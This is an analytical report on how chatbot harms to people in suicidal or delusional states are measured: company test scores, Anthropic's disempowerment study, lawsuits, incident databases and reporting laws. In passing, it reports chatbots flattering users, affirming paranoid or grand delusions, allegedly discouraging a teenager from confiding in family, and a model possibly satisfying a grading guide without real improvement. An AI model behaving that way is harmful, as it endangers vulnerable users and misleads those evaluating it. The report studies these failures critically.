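The clinicians saw the smallest improvement on every subject. This may be partly because they compared the new version with GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Another possible reason is that OpenAI trained the model on the same guides that it used for the automated scores, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without improving as much in a psychiatrist's judgment.

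The largest jumps on the automated test are probably due in part to how OpenAI chose the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its tests around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. A new model will nearly always do better than the old ones on cases chosen this way. The tests for psychosis and attachment were new, and OpenAI ran them on the August version retrospectively. Two tests that already existed when the August version came out showed smaller gains. Scores rose from 87% to 93% for conversations about the intent to self-harm, and from 81% to 89% for requests for instructions. Unsatisfactory replies fell by a little under half on each, close to the clinicians' 52%. Together, these numbers suggest that bad replies about suicide fell by between two fifths and two thirds, with a much wider range for psychosis.

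The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, which is a reason not to take the final scores too literally. Two people who each called half the replies undesired at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians did better than chance. But they still disagreed on roughly a quarter of replies, a larger share than the 3% to 9% that the new model failed on the automated tests. A score of 92% means the model satisfied OpenAI's guide in 92% of cases, and a panel of psychiatrists might well have given a different number.

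News reports have also mistaken test scores for live performance. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as crisis lines 9% of the time. The 9% comes from the 91% score on the suicide test, whose conversations OpenAI had selected because they were likely to go wrong.

The true failure rate in live use is not public. OpenAI said that undesired responses about suicide had fallen by 65%, but did not give the starting rate. If 1% of the nine million weekly messages with suicidal signs previously got a bad reply, a 65% fall would leave about 31,500 bad replies a week, or 315,000 if the starting rate was 10%. The missing rate would be more useful for judging how safe ChatGPT is than any of the percentages in the table.

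The live figures also exclude conversations that OpenAI's software failed to recognise as sensitive. If it is hard to tell that a user is in danger, the detector and the chatbot may well both miss it, since they work from the same words. The failure rate among detected conversations would then be lower than the rate among all dangerous ones.

OpenAI's May 2026 results have the same weakness. In long conversations where the risk became clear only gradually, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of danger to others, but the company did not give the rates before or after. It did give absolute scores for the short notes that now carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contained mistakes.

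Anthropic publishes more absolute scores for suicide and self-harm, though only from tests. In December 2025 Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5, then its latest large model, with the older Opus 4.1 under progressively harder conditions:

| Test | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A single message that clearly shows risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| A conversation of several messages | 56% | 86% |
| A real conversation that an older model may have handled badly | 36% | 91% |

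For the hardest test, Anthropic took conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and had the new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. The old model did nearly as well as the new one on single messages, but it responded appropriately in only 56% of the longer scenarios. A company that tested only single messages would have found almost nothing wrong with the old model.

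Even Opus 4.5 did poorly on a similar test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Anthropic gave the model older conversations in which Claude might have been flattering the user, and it changed course appropriately in only 10% of them. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did so in 37%. Anthropic attributed the difference to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, and said that Haiku's pushback could feel excessive. In simulated conversations, however, Opus 4.5 scored far better than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouraging delusions, so how safe it appears for someone losing touch with reality depends heavily on which test is used.

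### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Anthropic's post doesn't estimate how many Claude users show signs of suicidal thinking. The company's closest equivalent to OpenAI's prevalence figures is a study with a broader subject, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). *Who's in Charge?* analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the others came from the University of Toronto and the research group ACS.

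They were looking for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs about reality, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a reply that confirms a user's belief in a government plot has severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, whether or not the user acts on it.

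To protect privacy, the researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool that uses language models to read conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each measure. Clio grouped similar conversations and wrote summaries without verbatim quotations, which the researchers could study instead of the conversations.

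Severe potential for distorting reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorting value judgements and severe potential for distorting actions were rarer, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, a category that includes acute crises and imminent danger. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

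Routine use also lowers these overall rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of the traffic.

The more vulnerable a user appeared, the more often the conversation had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, and the more often there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief or taken an action they regretted. However, the same language model rated both the user's vulnerability and Claude's behaviour, so some of the link could come from the model rating everything more severely when a conversation was distressing.

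Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings against human ones, and more than 95% were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", the rating that matters most here. The initial screening also removed a little over 10% of the conversations that had moderate or severe levels of anything the study measured. The researchers say their results are not high-precision estimates.

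They also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% to have acted against their own values. Some users ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Others sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. These outcomes mostly fall short of serious harm, but neither company has published figures that come closer to measuring consequences in users' lives. The researchers consider the percentages a lower bound, since they could count only what users came back and mentioned in the same conversation.

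Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to see how the rates had changed, the researchers used more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of the new models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the people who leave ratings may also have changed. For instance, as models make fewer basic errors, fewer people may bother to complain about bad code, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects taken separately, so a shift in subjects can't fully explain it. The trend gives some reason to doubt that each new model is safer than the last.

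Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. When they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, their ratings were well below average. Satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of safety. In a June 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic reported that people's messages typically became more positive as the conversation went on, and took this as a sign that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. But a person's messages may also become more positive when Claude keeps confirming a grand delusion.

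### What the transcripts leave out

Neither company has published figures on what happened to people after they closed the chat. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether someone kept coming back or ended up in hospital. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the same limit. It covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing people some time after they receive guidance.

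In the same study, Anthropic reported that it trained its next models on artificial relationship conversations designed to elicit flattery, and that the rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance halved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. The company did not credit the training alone, because many things change between models. The companies have not published a test comparing otherwise identical models with and without safety training for suicide or psychosis.

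Critics also object that outsiders have to take the figures on trust. Mills Rodrigo blames much of the public's ignorance on the "intentional opacity" of the large technology companies. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for a chatbot law in Washington State, told Mills Rodrigo that he wanted more data from the model companies so that lawmakers could make better-informed decisions. The companies choose the definitions, the test conversations and the publication date. OpenAI consulted more than 170 clinicians, but it recruited them itself, and no outside auditor appears to have checked its estimates against the conversations.

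The companies can answer that conversations about suicide are among the most private people have. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed that human reviewers read some conversations about harming others and may refer them to the police. Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited their analysis to single conversations. OpenAI also says that its estimates may change materially, and that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its methods are still developing.

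Privacy doesn't explain why companies haven't published error rates, though it is a good reason to withhold transcripts. OpenAI could publish the share of its flags that are correct, and the failure rate in live conversations before and after each update, without identifying any user. When it changes its method, it could run the old and new methods together for a month to keep the figures comparable. Sharma and colleagues have released their rating instructions, so Google or Meta could apply the same definitions to their own chatbots. An outside auditor could also check a company's detector on conversations that users have agreed to share.

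Outcomes are harder to measure. To find out how many users who showed signs of being suicidal later died, someone would have to link accounts to names and names to death records, which many users would reasonably resent. A company could instead ask a random sample of users for permission in advance, but people in crisis might be the least likely to agree.

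## Court cases, news reports and incident databases

Company measurements are based on conversations and don't cover what happens after the user closes the chat. Court cases, news reports and incident databases start with a person who died or was harmed, and they connect the harm to a chatbot only if somebody thinks to look for one.

### How a death becomes a documented harm

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in early February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that her parents, best friend and therapist had not known she was suicidal. For months she had been writing about it to ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist named Harry. The Buffalo television station WKBW reported that she had told the chatbot to keep everything private and not to refer her to professionals.

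Her parents looked for an explanation in her journals, voice memos, text messages and search history, but found no trace of Harry. In July her best friend visited, asked to see the laptop and "thought to check this one last thing", as her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in an essay. The friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversations with Harry. Reiley happens to be a journalist, and The New York Times published her essay in August. The AI Incident Database reproduces the essay and bases *Incident 1190* on it.

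Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages. The harm has to be visible (detection), and someone has to connect it with an AI system (attribution). A record has to survive (recording) and reach a person willing to report it (disclosure). The report then has to enter a database (capture) and fit its definition of an incident (scope). Rottenberg's death was visible at once, but for five months nobody connected it with a chatbot. If the friend hadn't visited, if Rottenberg had deleted the conversations, or if nobody had been able to open the laptop, her death would probably have remained a suicide that her family couldn't explain. Her parents also decided not to sue, so a count of lawsuits still leaves her out.

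Rottenberg's parents searched hard and still missed the chatbot conversations, so even a determined family can overlook them. The press has covered so many cases that families who lose someone today are more likely to check, and the chance of finding such conversations has probably risen since early 2025.

Conversations with a chatbot are easier to find when they are on a phone that the family can open. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and spent ten days reading thousands of messages, according to The Independent. They sued OpenAI that August.

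Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. Lebanese police began examining his devices, and his family heard nothing for three months, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His father eventually found American lawyers, who filed a suit in October. A less persistent family, or one that couldn't find a lawyer abroad willing to take the case, might never have got further than the police investigation.

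### The public count in early December 2026

English-language news reports and court filings describe at least 16 people who died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot or asking it about suicide. The first was a Belgian man in March 2023 and the latest was Habib. Twelve had used ChatGPT, two Character.AI, one Google's Gemini and one the companion app Chai. At least ten of the deaths led to lawsuits. The post about ChatGPT that Sam Altman answered in January 2026 put the number at nine.

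Other deaths count as documented harms but are not classed as suicides. They include a teenager's overdose, the fatal seizure of a woman who had stopped taking her epilepsy medicine, and the death of a 76-year-old man who fell on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that he believed was a real woman. Reports also link chatbots to killings in the United States, Canada, Britain and South Korea. In several of these, the known evidence is that the accused asked a chatbot questions beforehand. A search engine might also have answered them, so this evidence doesn't show that the chatbot contributed to the killing.

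Ten of the 16 suicides happened in 2025 and three in 2026. This drop may reflect a delay in reporting rather than OpenAI's October 2025 update, because cases usually take months to become public. The delay was four to eight months for Rottenberg, Raine, Habib, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, and Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had used Character.AI. Even if the rate had not changed, many deaths from the summer and autumn of 2026 would not be public yet. The newest models will therefore tend to have the fewest documented deaths, however safe they are.

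Lawsuits are more numerous than deaths and harder to interpret. In February 2026 a California judge brought a group of ChatGPT suits into one proceeding. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) describes the group as 12 wrongful death suits. But the court's order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes a suit by Allan Brooks, who survived his month of delusions. Fortune (2025) reported that lawyers had filed seven suits on a single day the previous November and that four of the seven people concerned had died, so counting each suit as a death would have nearly doubled the number of those deaths.

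The San Francisco proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal. Some of the growth came in mid-October, when OpenAI faced 13 new complaints in two days. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists eight by US states, four by private individuals and a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three of the private suits together, one over Habib's death and two over harm to people's mental health.

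The risk of overcounting is greatest with the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which eight people died. The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that students, teachers and others who were there filed another 30 complaints in September. These people may all have good claims, but the claims all concern one attacker and one ChatGPT account.

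| Count | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Suicides in news reports and court filings | At least 16 people | Deaths from March 2023 to April 2026, any chatbot |
| Coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco | 33 | Deaths and non-fatal harms |
| Suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting | 30 complaints, plus suits by seven families | One attack with eight deaths |
| Suits by US states against OpenAI | 9, including Florida's in June | Mainly claims that OpenAI misled people about safety |

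Nobody has a comparable figure for harms that people survive. Some survivors sue. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a Californian with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Others contact the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have had delusions or other crises involving a chatbot, and for their families. Such a group hears about cases that would never reach a court. But people get in touch only once they realise that something went wrong, so those who still believe their delusions won't. Outsiders can also rarely check what people report.

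### What the parties say and what courts have decided

No court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot caused or contributed to any of these deaths. So far, courts have ruled on whether and where the cases can go ahead. In May 2025 a federal judge let Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, continue her suit against Character.AI, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A settlement may compensate a family without any finding about what the chatbot did.

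Another federal ruling concerned Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT had affirmed his paranoid beliefs about her. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the lawsuit against OpenAI, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI had argued that the suit was too similar to one already under way in a state court, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* explains. The ruling therefore did not address whether OpenAI was at fault, and the two suits concern the same two deaths.

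In San Francisco, the central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter rules of product liability. The families say that ChatGPT's emotional closeness to users is a design defect. If OpenAI wins this point, some claims could fail without a court deciding whether the conversations did harm.

OpenAI has answered the Raine family in more detail, calling the death devastating but denying responsibility. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he got around the chatbot's warnings by pretending to be writing about a character, and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. The parents quote replies in which, they say, ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. Both accounts of the log could be accurate, because a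 chatbot can repeatedly recommend a crisis line and still make things worse with its other replies. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI's defence is different when a user attacks others. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That is harder to argue for the Tumbler Ridge attack, because OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the authorities. The company decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. It has since changed its guidelines on when to contact the police.

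Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but share lawyers, and their complaints have long passages in common. They allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that "no system can be perfect" and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports.

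These are mostly consumer protection cases. A state can generally win one by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death. So even if all eight states won, that would not add eight deaths to the count or show how common such deaths are. The litigation could still be informative if the states obtain internal records and make them public.

### What the incident databases contain

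Two public databases try to collect AI harms of every kind. The AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. Volunteers send it articles and other documents, and human editors decide what to include. A small group of 123 named contributors accounts for 84% of submissions. The other database is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It takes clusters of news articles from a commercial service and sorts them with a language model. It had 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

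Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user, or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to search the AI Incident Database and estimate how many instances each entry described. The search found two matching entries for 2024, each describing one suicide. For 2025 it found 12 entries, describing an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 instances.

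Six of the 12 entries were about individuals who had died, harmed themselves or had suicidal thoughts. Three described safety tests, in which no real user was at risk. The other three were composite stories, which cover a general pattern instead of one event. One of these was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and another was about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Those two entries account for nearly all the growth from two instances to tens of thousands, so OpenAI made its record look much worse by publishing its estimate.

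The OECD monitor gave eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, one suicide remained for 2024 and three individual cases for 2025, with four people harmed. Duplicates arise because the monitor groups articles only if they appear within about four days of one another. It can therefore count one death as a new incident each time the press covers it, such as when the family sues, the company responds or a judge rules.

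Raw totals from either database are therefore too high to use as counts of people, while the cleaned totals seem too low. News reports and court filings now describe at least nine suicides in the United States in 2025 that involved a chatbot. After cleaning, the OECD monitor has three cases and the AI Incident Database has six, and not all of these were deaths. Some of the nine suicides became public after the researchers' search, and one database entry can cover several people. Even so, the databases seem to have missed some of these deaths, which had already passed the hardest stages of the funnel.

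Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents is probably a reasonable lower bound on harm, because so much harm goes unreported. That is plausible for the cleaned figures, but it doesn't hold for the 10,014, because nobody has shown that 10,014 people received a harmful reply, let alone came to harm. Careful reading can remove duplicates and composite stories, as it did when 77 entries became three cases, but it can't identify deaths that nobody connected with a chatbot.

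### Estimating bad replies instead

Because the databases held so few cases, the researchers built a separate estimate from company and web traffic figures. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and scaled up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and added up the weeks to get the yearly totals of about 4 million and 12 million relevant conversations.

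For the share of bad replies, they used OpenAI's test results for whichever model was the default at the time:

| Period | Assumed share of bad replies |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to July 2025 | 60% |
| August and September 2025 | 20% |
| October to December 2025 | 8% |

The totals of about 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 come from these shares, as does the fall of nearly half in the rate per conversation.

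The rise in the total doesn't depend much on how good the newer models were. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, about 5.4 million of that year's relevant conversations took place before August. At a failure rate of 60%, those alone would have produced about 3.2 million bad replies, more than in all of 2024. On the same assumptions, bad replies fell from about 640,000 in July 2025 to about 130,000 in December, a drop that the yearly total hides. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and a reversal within one period. If their inputs are right, the problem was shrinking quickly by the end of 2025, even in absolute terms.

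These inputs are uncertain because the failure rates come from test conversations that OpenAI deliberately made difficult. If old and new models alike fail a tenth as often in ordinary conversations, both yearly totals shrink by 90% and the trend stays the same. But the gap between the models may also be smaller outside the tests. The failure rate in the tests fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%, whereas OpenAI's clinicians found a fall of only 52%. Using the clinicians' figure from August onwards gives about 5.2 million bad replies in 2025, and the rate per conversation falls by about 30% instead of nearly half.

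The estimate also treats every chatbot as if it were ChatGPT. OpenAI's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the period, so this assumption applied to a growing share of chatbot use. Character.AI has far fewer users than ChatGPT, but they are often teenagers, and its characters tend to agree with them.

The researchers give their reading a weight of 58.6%, with 31.6% for no classifiable trend and 9.8% for harm per use having grown too. These weights come from a simulation in which each estimate of harm could be wrong by a factor of about two and each estimate of use by a factor of 1.5, both chosen by rough judgement. The simulation varies the four estimates independently, although the researchers calculated the harm figures from the use figures. An error in the 0.15%, for example, would affect both years alike and largely cancel out. The direction of the trend may therefore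 be more certain than the 58.6% weight, provided that OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations. The simulation does not separately account for the possibility that they don't.

The larger problem in measuring serious harm is that a bad reply may not injure anyone. In 2025 there were an estimated 4 million bad replies and a handful of documented cases of harm, or several hundred thousand bad replies for each case. Nobody knows how much of that gap reflects people who were not harmed and how much reflects harm that went unrecorded.

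### Which cases get through

Sudden deaths can lead to news coverage and lawsuits. Mengesha and colleagues consider an incident most likely to enter a database if it is dramatic, new and clearly related to AI, and if the victim speaks English and has the resources to be heard. They think slow, diffuse harm to people far from the institutions that keep records is the least likely to be included.

Five of the 16 documented suicides were of people under 18, a much larger share than minors make up of suicides in general. Teenagers may be more vulnerable to chatbots or use them more intensely. Their cases may also be more likely to be documented, because parents are more likely to have access to a child's phone and a child's death attracts more press attention. When an isolated adult dies, there may be nobody to check his chats. The researchers write that most high-profile cases involve teenagers.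 Most of the 16 do not, so the best-known cases appear to involve even younger people than the documented ones.

Eight of the 12 people who had used ChatGPT died in the United States, which has about 18% of its users. If the rest of the world had the same rate of such deaths per user, and its cases came to light as often, there would be about 44 documented deaths instead of 12. The real difference may be smaller, because the US suicide rate is above the world average and Americans may use ChatGPT differently. Chance also affects an estimate based on only eight deaths. But the estimate doesn't include cases missed inside the United States, and Rottenberg's was nearly missed.

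Lawsuits are filtered further because someone has to decide that a case is worth bringing. Tech Justice Law had filed about 16 complaints against OpenAI by mid-October 2026, so the number of lawsuits depends partly on how many clients one small organisation can take on. Lawyers will also prefer cases with a full transcript and shocking replies. Those cases are good evidence that a chatbot can respond terribly to someone in danger, but a poor guide to how it usually responds.

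Someone who talks to a chatbot through the night for six weeks, becomes manic and goes to hospital has suffered a serious harm. If that person recovers, there may be no police inquiry, lawsuit or news article, and the patient may not want anyone to know. Mengesha and colleagues accept that some harms are too private or diffuse for incident reports to capture, and give chatbots and self-harm as their example. For these harms, they recommend surveys and data from the companies.

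## Official reports and the undercounting known from other industries

Families, lawyers and reporters largely decide which chatbot deaths become public. The law requires makers of medicines, medical devices and automated cars to report serious harms to a regulator by a deadline, so they have less control than AI companies over what stays private. Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents too, but most define an incident so narrowly that a single death doesn't count.

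### Who must report one adult's suicide

Suppose a 40-year-old man talks to a general-purpose chatbot most nights for five months and then dies by suicide. Two weeks later his sister finds the conversations and sends them to the company. Does the company have to tell any authority?

In the European Union, a company probably has to report even a single death linked to its chatbot. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death or to serious harm to someone's health. Under the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, a company has ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, counted from when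 it learns that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the death is enough to require a report. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, while Meta declined.

The company itself judges whether the suspicion is reasonable, so it might decide that it has nothing to report if, as OpenAI says of Adam Raine, the user was already suicidal before he used the chatbot. Article 55 also covers only models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, so it may not cover a companion app that runs on a small model. The article has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025, including GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for the first seven months of that year.

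Article 73 of the same Act sets similar deadlines for "high-risk" systems, whose providers report to national authorities. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing credit, but not ordinary conversation, so Article 73 would not cover the man's death. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk rules from August of that year to December 2027. Neither article requires anyone to publish individual reports.

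In the United States, the laws with the tightest deadlines cover disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will give them 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Illinois has adopted the same two deadlines, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

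Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law is mainly concerned with "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in particular ways, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon. An incident with fewer victims must also be reported if the developer loses control of the model and someone is hurt, or if someone is hurt because the model was stolen. A chatbot that gives a suicidal man terrible replies is not out of its developer's control in the usual sense, so his death would almost certainly not have to be reported. California's definition is very similar.

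The public won't see these reports either, because California and New York exempted them from their public records laws. From 2028, New York's governor and legislative leaders will receive a yearly summary that names nobody. The man's sister could report his death to New York, but the death would have to meet the same definition.

Laws on companion chatbots come closer to the man's case. California defines these chatbots by what a system can do, not by how a company markets it, and Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to send a yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to Knobbe Martens' *State Spotlight*, the report covers a company's protocols on suicidal thoughts and how many times the company referred users to crisis services. It must not include personal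 information, and the office must post the data online, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

The man would appear in this report, at most, as a few of those referrals. The total will also be hard to interpret, because a company whose chatbot quickly suggests a crisis line will report more referrals than a careless competitor. An earlier draft of the California bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to undergo regular outside audits. Publishing the number of detections alongside the number of referrals would have shown roughly how often a company noticed a user in danger and did not refer them to anyone.

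Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent if it can and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). That section doesn't require the company to tell the state. The duty to keep records could still matter a great deal, because a family may not think to look for the conversations until months later. But the law protects only people under 18, so the company would have no such duty for an adult like Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29.

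Adam's Law also requires a public mechanism for reporting risks to children. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* describes it as "overseen by the Attorney General", but under the section that creates it, reports go to the company. Under the stronger June draft, the Attorney General would have set up a separate public reporting mechanism, and people could have read what others had reported to a company.

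California's SB 1119 is the only US companion chatbot law that requires both risk assessments for children and independent audits, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*. The Attorney General can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). From 2028, the Attorney General will publish a yearly report on the audits, according to GovBuddy. An audit checks whether a company follows the law, not how many children were harmed.

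New York's chatbot law, signed on 28 October 2026, also covers only minors. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, it bans 12 categories of unsafe features, and residents will be able to complain to the Attorney General through an online portal. These complaints could be a useful source if the state publishes them, but they depend on a parent knowing about the conversations.

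Other states have taken a similar approach. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, identify four principles that the laws broadly share: disclosing that the chatbot is an AI, protecting minors, responding to suicidal users, and limiting claims to be a professional. Reporting deaths to a regulator is not one of them. The Australian government announced a "digital duty of care" in November 2024 that would require online services to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The announcement covered how companies design and run their services and did not include a duty to report individual deaths.

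| Law | When it applies | Who receives what | Can the public see it? | Must the company report the man's death? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | AI Office: serious incidents, within ten days for a death under the Code | No | Probably |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Mostly from December 2027 | National authorities: serious incidents with high-risk systems | No | No |
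| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services: critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Only anonymised summaries | No |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | State office: critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | No | Almost certainly not |
| California SB 243 | First reports due July 2027 | Office of Suicide Prevention: yearly number of crisis referrals | Yes | No |
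| California SB 1119 | Mostly from July 2027 | A parent: a child's death or serious self-harm | Only a yearly report on audits | No |
| New York chatbot law | From January 2027 | Attorney General: complaints from residents | Unclear | No, it covers only minors |

The claim that chatbots have "no reporting regime" is therefore out of date in the EU. In the United States, it is still nearly true for adults, who make up most of the documented suicides. The EU's reports are confidential, so they hardly help researchers count deaths.

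### What OpenAI knew before Tumbler Ridge

A report filed after a death can't prevent it, and the company may have seen the danger months earlier. OpenAI closed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, but decided not to call the police. Canadian law didn't require it to. The attacker later opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooting, in which eight people were killed.

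Later that month, OpenAI wrote to the Canadian government to explain what it was changing. Under its new criteria, staff can refer a case to the police without the user having mentioned a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases, and OpenAI was to give the Canadian police a direct contact at the company. OpenAI said that under these criteria it would have referred the account it closed in June.

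This is probably an improvement, but the policy is voluntary. OpenAI could raise its threshold again, and other companies can set theirs wherever they like. The reporting laws wouldn't have changed much in this case. In June 2025 nobody had been hurt, so there was no incident to report, and the eventual toll was well below the threshold of more than fifty victims in the California and New York laws. The EU's definition would cover a comparable attack in Europe if the company suspected that its model had contributed, but only after the attack.

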